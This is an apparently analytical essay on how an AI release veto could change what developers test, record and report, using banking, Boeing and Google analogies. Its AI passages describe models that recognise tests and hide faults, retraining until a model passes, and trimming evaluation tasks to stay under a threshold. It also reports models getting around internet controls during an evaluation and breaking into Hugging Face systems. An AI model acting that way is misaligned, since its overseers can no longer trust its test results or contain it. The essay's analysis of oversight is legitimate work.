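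In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta declined to penalize Google for lost chats in the government's case over internet search. But he wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail", and described how the company had trained employees not to create damaging evidence. Together these rulings are good evidence that a large technology company can keep sensitive discussions out of its permanent records for years.

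The evidence about Meta is more disputed. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked internal research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said the lawyers became more involved after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked other internal research in 2021. Meta replied that its critics had stitched a few examples together into a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. It is still unclear how often lawyers intervened, because the leaked documents are only a selection and Meta's count doesn't cover what lawyers changed in the approved studies.

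### Fear of a lawsuit and fear of a veto

In the Google cases, the people who might read the records were opponents in court. Meta's lawyers were allegedly worried about lawsuits, leaks and hostile publicity. No regulator was deciding whether a product could go on sale in any of these cases.

A plaintiff usually reads a company's records after something has gone wrong, and uses them to prove what the company knew. A company that worries only about lawsuits therefore has a reason to record few doubts, even if it tests a lot. A reviewer with a veto reads the records before release. If the developer has the burden of proof, a missing record can block the release, much as a missing tax paper can prevent a company from getting a clean audit opinion. If the reviewer has the burden, sparse records help the developer, as they do in a lawsuit.

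A developer would probably face both threats at once. In the Textron case, the trial court held that the company lost attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential, by showing its papers to Ernst & Young. A developer that gave its lawyers' analysis to an outside reviewer might likewise lose the right to keep it from plaintiffs. Fear of lawsuits could then make the developer less candid, even with a reviewer it trusted. Confidentiality rules might reduce that fear.

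### Which AI records are most at risk?

Test logs are probably the records least at risk, because software creates them automatically and a developer needs them to convince a reviewer that a model passed. A reviewer could adopt the audit inspectors' rule and give no credit for a test without a log. But that rule gives the developer a reason to keep logs only of tests for which it wants credit, not of a failed test that the reviewer has never heard of.

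Draft risk assessments are more like Textron's percentages. Suppose an employee writes that a safeguard has a 30% chance of failing against a skilled attacker. A reviewer would want to examine that estimate first, and a plaintiff would want to quote it. If the rules require only a final report, staff may leave the number out of the draft and discuss it in a meeting instead. That would also hurt the company, because colleagues who missed the meeting could not check the estimate or notice if it later changed.

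Dissent is what firms are most likely to stop writing down. A developer can win approval without a record of employees' objections, and a single email can prove that managers had been warned. After a few such emails turn up in court, lawyers may advise staff to raise concerns by phone. A reviewer who reads only the final documents would then see no sign that staff had disagreed.

A developer could also ask its lawyers to commission a safety test, hoping the results would count as work product. Under Boudin's reasoning, that would be hard to argue if the developer had to run the test anyway to win approval, because the test would serve an ordinary business purpose. Torruella pointed out that several other appeals courts protect papers prepared because of expected litigation, even if they also inform a business decision. The outcome could therefore depend on where the case is heard. A law that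 required specific tests and records would weaken any claim that they exist only because of a lawsuit.

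## How are borderline results presented to someone who can say no?

A developer can run every required test, keep full records and still choose how to describe the results. The choice matters most when a result falls close to a threshold and the reader can refuse permission. Large banks have been in a similar position since the late 1990s. They estimate their own risks, supervisors use the estimates to decide how much capital the banks must hold, and later losses show whether the estimates were too low. Economists can therefore measure when banks understate their risks, and roughly by how much.

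### What bank examiners can order

US bank examiners can read a bank's internal documents and question its managers. When they find a problem, they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. They also grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, management, exposure to market prices and several other things. If a bank doesn't fix its problems, the agencies can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. In the worst case, the authority that licensed the bank can close it.

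Supervisors mostly control a bank's risks through its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier banks need more capital, which is expensive to raise, so a bank usually saves money if its risks look small. Under an outside veto, by contrast, a bad result could stop an AI developer's product altogether.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, set the first common capital rules in 1988. Those rules sorted assets into a few broad categories, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million company loan whether the borrower was strong or weak. This rewarded banks for picking the riskiest borrowers in each category, since these paid the most interest. In 1996 the committee let large banks measure the risk of their trading with their own models, and in 2004 it extended this to loans. Supervisors had to approve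 each model and could withdraw approval, but they relied on the banks' numbers because the banks knew far more about their own positions.

### Value at risk and the penalty for underestimating it

Value at risk is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its trading in a given period. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors call each such day an exception.

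Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, describe how a bank's value-at-risk estimate determined the capital it needed. The bank converted its one-day estimate to a ten-day estimate, usually by multiplying by the square root of ten, and then multiplied the result by at least three. With a multiplier of three, a bank with a one-day value at risk of $10 million needed about $95 million of capital.

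Supervisors counted exceptions over the past year to discourage low estimates. A bank with four or fewer was in the green zone and kept the multiplier of three. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rose with each exception. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier was four. The Basel Committee also wrote that the burden in the yellow zone should be on the bank "to prove that their model is fundamentally sound".

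Suppose the bank in the example reports $8 million when the honest figure is $10 million. Its capital requirement falls from $95 million to $76 million. If its profits and losses follow a bell curve, it should expect about eight exceptions a year, compared with two or three for an honest bank. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, which brings the requirement back to $95 million. The penalty therefore cancels the understatement from then on, but the bank has already benefited from holding less capital. In a calm year, it might have no exceptions and face no penalty.

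### What happened when capital was scarce

Begley and colleagues collected data on 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They compared each bank's capital at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, but it should still have one exception in 100 days. Extra exceptions are therefore a sign that a bank's estimate is too low, however much risk it takes.

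The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), it had 1.17 more exceptions the next quarter. The researchers calculate that this increase corresponds to understating risk by about 20%, as in the example above. The average bank needed about $1.7 billion of capital for trading risk in 2008, so understating risk by that much would have cut this requirement by more than $300 million.

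Bad models could produce the same pattern, because some banks may have been unprepared for the financial crisis and so lost capital and misjudged risk at the same time. Begley and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in a quarter, but neither adjustment fully rules this out. They therefore also compared banks already heading for the yellow zone, which had less to lose from a few more exceptions, with banks expected to stay in the green zone. The first group averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter and the second averaged 0.28. The difference is large, but only 24 of the 445 observations were in the yellow group.

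The relationship between low capital and extra exceptions was much stronger in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Banks' estimates were least reliable when supervisors most needed them. In the calm years from 2002 to 2006, banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, far fewer than accurate models would produce. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks may have overstated their risk to stay in the green zone. A threshold can therefore make a firm cautious if crossing it would be expensive and the firm can easily afford to stay well clear.

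The Basel Committee has since moved from value at risk to a measure of the average loss on the worst days, and limited how far a bank's own models can lower its total capital requirement. Countries have adopted the changes at different speeds. US agencies proposed new capital rules on March 19, 2026, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

Loans give banks more room for judgment than trading does, because a borrower may take years to default. Plosser and Santos explain in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that, under the 2004 rules, the capital a bank needs for a loan depends partly on its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. For a typical $100 million company loan, a bank needs about $9.2 million of capital if it puts the yearly chance of default at 2%, $7.4 million at 1%, and $5.6 million at 0.5%.

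Germany introduced the model-based rules gradually, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could compare loans under the new rules with loans under the old ones. It found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. An earlier version of the paper put the gap between estimated and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. It also reported that banks charged higher interest on loans under the new rules, although they told supervisors that these loans were less risky. This suggests that the lenders knew about the risk and charged for it, so overoptimistic models probably don't explain the whole gap.

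Plosser and Santos studied US loans that several banks made jointly. Each bank reported its own estimate of the same borrower's chance of default, so the borrower's true risk could not explain differences between the estimates. In *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), they found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The effect was greater for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. In the 2014 version, they estimated that banks' average estimates could differ by as much as one percentage point.

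The low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates borrowers paid. If a bank's reported estimate has little relation to the rate it charges, the bank probably based the rate on something it didn't report. A reviewer of AI models could similarly compare what a developer tells regulators with what it tells customers. A developer that tells a regulator its model is mediocre at finding software flaws, but tells customers it is excellent, has probably slanted one of the two descriptions.

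Some disagreement between lenders is honest. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used confidential supervisory data to examine why banks gave different estimates for the same loan. The estimates differed partly because of incentives, but also because banks used different models and had different private information about the borrower. One low estimate is therefore little evidence of a bank's motives. However, the estimates fall when the bank is short of capital, which suggests a slant.

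### What JPMorgan told its supervisor

In early 2012 a JPMorgan office in London held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion on it. In March 2013 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a detailed account based on emails, recorded calls and interviews.

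In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit for several days, which also put the whole bank over its limit. JPMorgan raised the limit temporarily and then adopted a new model that cut the office's reported value at risk by about half. It told its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), about the breach and the new model, but the OCC did not investigate. In May the bank dropped the new model and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

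According to the subcommittee, JPMorgan also left data about the office out of some regular reports to the OCC and did not fully answer the examiners' questions. At a meeting in late January, the office told examiners that it expected the portfolio to shrink. By the end of March, the portfolio was about three times its size at the start of the year. The bank waited until early May to tell examiners how big the losses had become.

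The traders also changed how they valued their positions. These contracts had no single market price, only a range between what buyers offered and what sellers asked. Until January the traders had generally used the middle of the range. As losses grew, they increasingly chose the end that made the losses look smaller. Accounting rules allow some judgment about which price in the range is fair, and in May the bank's accountants concluded the valuations were acceptable. In July JPMorgan reversed that conclusion and reduced its first-quarter income by $660 million before tax, because the traders' emails and recorded calls suggested they had tried to hide losses.

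Most of the individual prices looked defensible, and an examiner who checked a few might have found nothing wrong. The slant showed up only in the total and in the change from earlier practice. Even then, intent was hard to prove. Prosecutors charged two of the traders with fraud in 2013 and dropped the case in 2017. JPMorgan admitted breaking securities laws and paid about $920 million to US and UK regulators.

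### Silicon Valley Bank's better-looking risk

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, old bonds that pay low rates lose value. Deposits can offset this loss if customers leave their money in the bank for years at low interest. The bank's measured risk therefore depended heavily on how long it assumed customers would stay.

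Silicon Valley Bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk. In April 2022, as rates were rising, it began to assume that customers would keep their deposits at the bank longer, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. The new assumption lowered the measured risk without changing anything the bank owned. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, later judged that the evidence for the change was poor, because many of the deposits were recent and higher rates usually make customers move their money sooner.

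The bank treated its liquidity tests in a similar way. These tests estimate whether a bank could pay depositors who withdraw in a crisis. SVB repeatedly failed its own tests from July 2022. It raised some extra funding but also switched to less conservative assumptions that hid part of the problem, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Regulators closed the bank on March 10.

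Supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve lists 31 open findings at the time of the failure:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, including one on the design of the bank's stress tests |
| May 2022 | Found the board, internal audit and risk management ineffective |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's overall rating |
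| November 2022 | Issued a finding on its interest-rate models, seven months after the change |
| March 2023 | Had not completed a planned downgrade for interest-rate risk when the bank failed |

According to the ABA Banking Journal, the Federal Reserve's inspector general criticized the delay before the August downgrade and concluded that supervisors had not examined closely enough how rising rates affected the bank's investments. Supervisors had the power to act sooner. In interviews for the Federal Reserve's review, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticizing one. No formal policy required this, but staff began gathering more evidence, which caused delays and sometimes led them to take no action. In 2021, for example, they told the bank to expect an agreement on fixing its information technology, then dropped the idea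 because they thought policymakers would not support it.

The Federal Reserve acknowledged that it is hard to tell how much this pressure affected SVB. Its leaders have since criticized the 2023 review as rushed and narrow, and have commissioned another (Federal Reserve, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*). In July 2026, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited a news report that the contractor on the new review had asked for more time.

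Silicon Valley Bank mostly persuaded itself that it was safe, and its examiners were slow to challenge it. An AI developer with a disappointing test result could likewise persuade itself that its model is safe by changing an assumption, such as how many attempts a real attacker would make. A reviewer with a veto but also a heavy burden of proof might need months to show that the new assumption was wrong.

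### Why stricter supervisors can get more accurate reports

Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, found evidence against the idea that stricter supervisors receive worse information, which is what we would expect if fear of consequences were all that mattered. They studied US commercial banks from 2001 to 2010 and measured strictness by how regulators enforced capital requirements. They then looked at how often banks had to correct the financial reports they file with regulators. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, they looked especially at errors that had overstated the banks' capital.

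Strict regulators were more likely to force corrections. The effect was strongest before economic downturns and at banks with riskier assets, where a misleading report can do the most harm. An older article, *Financial statements and reality*, similarly found that banks with new or growing problems often underreported them, and that examinations played a significant part in correcting the reports.

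These studies show that strict supervision can improve the final record, but not that it makes banks more forthcoming. Correcting an error after an examiner finds it doesn't show that a bank is candid. If strict regulators had made banks more honest from the start, the banks might have had fewer errors to correct.

A stricter regulator can still make honesty more attractive. It may demand more after a bad result, which gives a bank more reason to hide one, but it may also check harder, which makes hiding riskier. Suppose a bank gains 10 by shading a result, and the regulator catches one such bank in ten and fines it 80. The expected fine is 8, so shading pays. If stricter demands raise the gain to 20 and nothing else changes, the bank has even more reason to shade. But if the regulator also catches three such banks in ten, the expected fine rises to 24, and the bank does better to report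 honestly.

A lenient regulator may also want good numbers itself. In 2011 the European Banking Authority required large banks to raise their capital ratios. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that banks substantially increased the capital they reported by changing which deductions they made, without raising a matching amount of shareholders' money or reducing their risk. The practice varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities allowed their own banks to do this. A government that wants its country's AI companies to stay ahead could likewise have reason to accept a favorable interpretation of their results.

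Tougher regulation can also make firms less open with people other than the regulator. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened US banking rules, large banks became less likely to issue earnings forecasts that contained bad news, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Banking Regulation on Voluntary Disclosures*. But those forecasts were for investors, so the finding doesn't show that banks told examiners less.

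Bank supervisors can eventually see when a bank has underestimated its risk, because trading losses arrive every day and loan defaults within a few years. A reviewer of AI models would mostly lack this check. A dangerous ability might never cause an accident even if the developer underestimated it, and if it did, the error would be discovered too late to prevent the harm.

### A score of 46% against a threshold of 50%

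Suppose a regulator treats an AI model as dangerous if it can complete at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer gives the model 265 tasks and it completes 122, or 46%. Another set of similar tasks would give a slightly different score, so the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, which is 40% to 52%.

The developer could truthfully write either that the model scored below the threshold or that it can't rule out that the model is above it. With no other information, the chance that the true rate is 50% or more is about one in ten. Whether that is low enough depends on how much damage the model could do, which the score doesn't measure.

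With this evidence, whether release goes ahead depends on who has the burden of proof. If the reviewer must show that the true rate is at least 50%, release goes ahead, because most of the interval lies below 50%. If the developer must show that the true rate is below 50%, release waits, because the interval extends to 52%.

The developer could also report an 80% interval, which would run from 42% to just under 50%, and say that the whole range was below the threshold. If it instead ran about 600 tasks and got the same score, even the 95% interval would have an upper end of 50%. As in the payoff model, only a developer that bears the burden of proof has a reason to run the extra tasks.

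The interval covers luck in the choice of tasks, but not weak elicitation. If the developer gives the model a second attempt at each failed task and it completes one in ten of them, the score rises from 46% to about 51%. Whether to count second attempts is a matter of judgment, because a real attacker could often try again, but might not know which attempt had worked or might be caught after the first one.

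A regulator could allow for such doubts by adding a margin for error, for example by requiring a measured score below 40%. The table shows how the decision depends on the rule:

| Rule for release | One attempt: 46% (40% to 52%) | Two attempts: 51% (45% to 57%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 50% | Release | No release |
| Burden on the reviewer: release unless the whole interval is above 50% | Release | Release |
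| Burden on the developer: release only if the whole interval is below 50% | No release | No release |
| Ten-point margin: score below 40% | No release | No release |

The second attempt changes the decision only under the first rule, but the other rules have borderline cases too, at different scores. For instance, when the burden is on the developer, a score of about 44% would be just low enough for release, so a developer with 46% has a reason to look for a way to lower the score by two percentage points.

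It might find them by checking the tasks for mistakes. Suppose staff examine the 122 tasks the model completed and decide that 11 were flawed, perhaps because the answer was easy to guess. Removing those tasks lowers the score to 43.7%, and the interval now ends just below 50%. Each removal may be reasonable. But if staff had also checked the tasks the model failed and found the same share flawed, the score would have returned to 46%.

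Staff using honest judgment would check successes and failures by the same rule, preferably one they wrote before seeing the results, and would report both scores. Staff influenced by motivated reasoning would check only the successes, because those results worry them, and would sincerely believe they had improved the test. The developer misstates the result if it reports 43.7% as the score on the full test, or says it checked every task when it didn't.

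A ban on false statements would cover deliberate lies but not motivated reasoning, which gives the reviewer the same wrong number. Karnofsky's account of pressure inside Anthropic suggests that well-meaning staff could be prone to motivated reasoning, and penalties for lying would not deter people who think they are telling the truth. The reviewer would need to see which tasks the developer removed from the test, why it removed them, and what the score was before.

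## Would key decisions move to where the reviewer cannot see them?

If a test isn't part of the review, the reviewer can't ask why the developer removed tasks from it. A developer facing a veto could make the important decisions before the review begins, or use its model in a way the rule doesn't cover. If the rule is the developer's own safety framework, the developer could also word it so loosely that almost nothing would violate it.

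### How Boeing protected an early decision

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in June 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient airplane. One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the MAX was fit to fly. Another group, with different staff and reporting lines, had to decide how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need.

Pilots could complete "Level B" training in a few hours on a computer or tablet, but "Level D" generally meant time in a full-flight simulator. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if its pilots needed simulator training. In an agreement with the US Department of Justice (2021), Boeing admitted that one of its goals in designing the airplane was to keep the required training no stricter than Level B. One employee described a directive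 not to "create any differences" that might lead to more training.

The MAX's larger engines made its nose pitch up in sharp, high-speed turns that passenger flights would not normally make, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. In June 2015 Boeing told the FAA's training group that MCAS could operate only in those turns. Boeing later widened the software's speed range from about 60–80% of the speed of sound to about 20–80%, which included speeds near takeoff and landing. It told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness about the change, but not the training group.

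In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B, assuming that Boeing would not significantly change the airplane's systems. Three months later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither employee corrected the group's mistake, and Boeing told the group to delete MCAS from its training report.

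Two of the airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also blamed faulty engineering assumptions and grossly insufficient FAA oversight. Boeing admitted that its employees had conspired to defraud the FAA's training group, though a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

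The FAA had the power to refuse, and some of its staff knew about the change to MCAS. But Boeing had spent five years designing and selling the airplane on the expectation of cheap training, and an honest update put that work at risk. An AI developer could end up in the same position by promising customers an ability or a launch date before a reviewer has seen the model. And if an AI regulator had separate teams for hacking, biological weapons and internal use, a developer could truthfully say it had told the regulator about a problem even if the team that needed to know had not been told.

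### Training until the model passes

During training, AI developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, and test them. If a snapshot deceives users or resists being shut down, staff can change the training and test again. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025.

Critics objected that a developer who keeps retraining and retesting a model until it passes will always end up with a model that passes. The extra training may have removed the fault, or it may only have taught the model to behave well in situations that resemble the test. A sufficiently capable model could also recognize the test and hide the fault. The final score would look equally good in all three cases.

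But developers test models to find faults and fix them before release, and nobody would want a developer to leave a known fault in place just to keep a test informative. Both the objection and this reply are right, as the earlier payoff example shows. Suppose again that 20% of models are dangerous and the strong test catches 90% of those. The developer retrains every model that fails until it passes. Retraining removes the danger in half of these cases and only hides it from the test in the rest.

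The developer then releases a dangerous model 11% of the time, compared with 20% if it had never tested. So the testing makes the public safer. But a reviewer who thought the model had passed on its first attempt would estimate the chance of danger at about 2.4%. If the model then passed an equally good second test that nobody had used to guide its training, the chance of danger would fall from 11% to about 1.2%.

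Anthropic researchers who worked on the Opus 4 assessment replied that they had changed their tests as they learned more and relied less on tests that had already guided the training. They said they had not trained the model on examples from a fixed test of its most serious possible faults, such as pretending to share its developer's goals. They also thought a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up in one of the earlier snapshots. But one of them accepted that the problem returns in a different form, because a developer can keep training until even its best testers find nothing.

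Early snapshots of a model would help an outside reviewer judge how well staff had fixed a fault. It is more reassuring if the fault disappears from many different tests after staff deal with its cause than if it disappears only from the test they were using. But a developer that expected the reviewer to hold early failures against it would prefer to hand over only the finished model, so the reviewer would see the final score without knowing how the developer reached it.

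### Staying outside the rule

Some companies have changed their business to avoid a rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission let companies delay complying with Section 404, the law on reporting weak financial controls, if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares. This gave companies near that threshold a reason to stay below it.

Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that exempt companies invested less than comparison companies and paid more cash to their shareholders. The exempt companies also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, reported lower earnings and disclosed more bad news. Bad news can lower a company's share price, which helps keep the company below the exemption threshold. Peter Iliev also found signs in 2010 that companies had managed the value of their shares to stay exempt, so he estimated the rule's effects using companies'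 size in 2002, before the exemption could affect it. The rule raised audit costs but also led companies to report earnings more cautiously, so companies that stayed small avoided a rule that had some benefit.

Banking has a different version of the problem, in which the risky activity moves to another company. In March 2013, US supervisors warned banks about lending to heavily indebted companies. They said that debt above six times yearly earnings before interest, taxes and similar items would raise concerns in most industries. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found in 2018 that the large, closely supervised banks cut back on these loans, but only after supervisors clarified the guidance in late 2014.

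Some of the lending moved to nonbanks, such as investment firms, which the guidance didn't cover. The researchers did not find that nonbanks lent more carelessly. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks.

The leading AI developers are too big to stay below most size thresholds. For example, California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. A smaller rival might stay just under one of these limits. A large developer would be more likely to act like the banks, by licensing a model to a company outside the law's reach and earning money from it there.

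### Internal use, previews and a coding model

The simplest way to avoid a veto on release is to use the model only inside the company, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to reduce the risks of a model with "High" dangerous abilities before deploying it, but promised safeguards during development only for models that reached the next level, "Critical".

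A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a similar gap. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy detailed information about an advanced model before deploying it. MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligent AI, praised the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but criticized it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use.

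In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a hacking evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI had no plans to release (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A reviewer who looked only at releases would not have examined it. No outside body had to approve OpenAI's releases, however, so the incident is not evidence that OpenAI kept the model internal to avoid a review.

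A veto that covers only release could make developers more candid. Suppose a model is worth 100 to its developer if released and 40 if used only inside the company. A refusal would then lose the developer 60, instead of the 100 it would lose if the veto also covered internal use, so it would have less reason to hide a bad result. But the developer would still be using the dangerous model internally.

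Developers can also disagree with outsiders about what counts as a release. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without the safety report it usually publishes. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the model "experimental", had already tested it for safety and would publish the report when the model became generally available. It published one in April. A preview can be a sensible way to find problems while few people use a model, but this one was open to the public. A law could prevent such disagreements by defining release according to who can use a model, whatever the company calls it.

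Whether an upgrade counts as a new model can be just as unclear. Google's safety framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Brittney Gallagher describes one update in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

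Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher suspects, mainly from the timing, that Deep Think had been running on that newer model all along. But even on Google's account, Deep Think's performance had more than doubled on one test, and the public had no new evaluation to read.

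In the xAI case, the question is whether a rule applies to a particular kind of model. In August 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. By Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. The company reportedly held that the threshold didn't apply, because it had designed the model for coding.

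This argument has some merit, because people ask a coding tool fewer questions about the world than they ask a general assistant, so a test of conversational honesty may be a weaker measure of the harm it could do. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. The bigger problem is that xAI decided for itself whether the exception was justified. A reviewer might have accepted the exception, but could have required xAI to state it in the framework before anyone knew the score. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

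### When the developer writes the rule

New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Each developer mostly decides what to promise in its framework. Schwab argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that this rewards companies for writing frameworks they are unlikely to break, even if those frameworks do little to prevent a catastrophe. Under the RAISE Act, developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to use any.

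Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

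A company that risked a fine for every ambitious promise might stop making them. A separate legal document can be useful because it lets the company keep those promises in a voluntary policy. But outsiders can then enforce only the more modest promises in the legal document, and the company can drop the others, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause.

Legal risk can't be the only reason for vague wording, because the vague phrases Stelling and colleagues found were in frameworks that companies published before either state law took effect. Those companies may have been unsure what would work, or wanted to keep their options open.

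Vague wording also helps a developer after it has seen a result. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High ability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded the wording was clear, but no independent body had the job of settling the dispute before release.

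A veto would give developers more reason to word their promises weakly. SB 53's fines are small for companies of this size. But suppose a regulator could refuse a release whenever the developer had broken its own framework. In the payoff example, a release is worth 100, so if the refusal were final, a specific promise with a 5% chance of going unmet would reduce the developer's expected payoff by 5. A promise only to "consider" the same step would not reduce it. Stricter enforcement could therefore lead developers to make fewer promises that the regulator can enforce.

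The alternative is for somebody else to set the minimum. Gallagher points to US accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. She also discusses a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would choose the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that AI changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, but she doesn't think developers should write them alone either.

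Schwab wants outside assessors to judge both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. She admits that judging the framework is the hardest part, because no authoritative standard exists. Developers would also lobby whoever wrote one. A standard written by outsiders can still miss the danger. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

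### Reviewing the model earlier

If decisions move ahead of the review, the reviewer can start earlier. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for three stages of a model's life. Before a model moves from one stage to the next, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 describes the stages in detail:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
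|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Training to act as intended, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Many more users, tasks and outside systems | Training to act as intended, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI considers the risk to change greatly when its staff start using a model, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before then, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether staff can monitor it effectively. It also replays past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. A review that began only at public release would come after these tests and after staff had started using the model.

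OpenAI may start even earlier. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing to train any of their most advanced models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The paper described full safety cases as a goal OpenAI was still working toward.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may check decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. These reviews are internal, but an outside reviewer could use similar checkpoints, as government evaluators would under the SAFE AI Act.

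A review before staff use would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened earlier, at the research stage. Models can also do important work at that stage. OpenAI gave the example of assigning 10,000 agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could keep a model in "research" and give it increasingly valuable work. A reviewer would therefore need to ask what the model is doing and what it can access, whatever the company calls the stage.

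Earlier review also has drawbacks. At each checkpoint, staff must again decide how much bad news to report. If each of three reviews wrongly flagged 5% of safe models, and the errors were independent, about 14% of safe models would face at least one false alarm. The evidence is also weaker early on, when the model is unfinished and testers have had little time to learn what it can do. More results would be open to interpretation, and the developer would have more chances to choose the interpretation that suits it.

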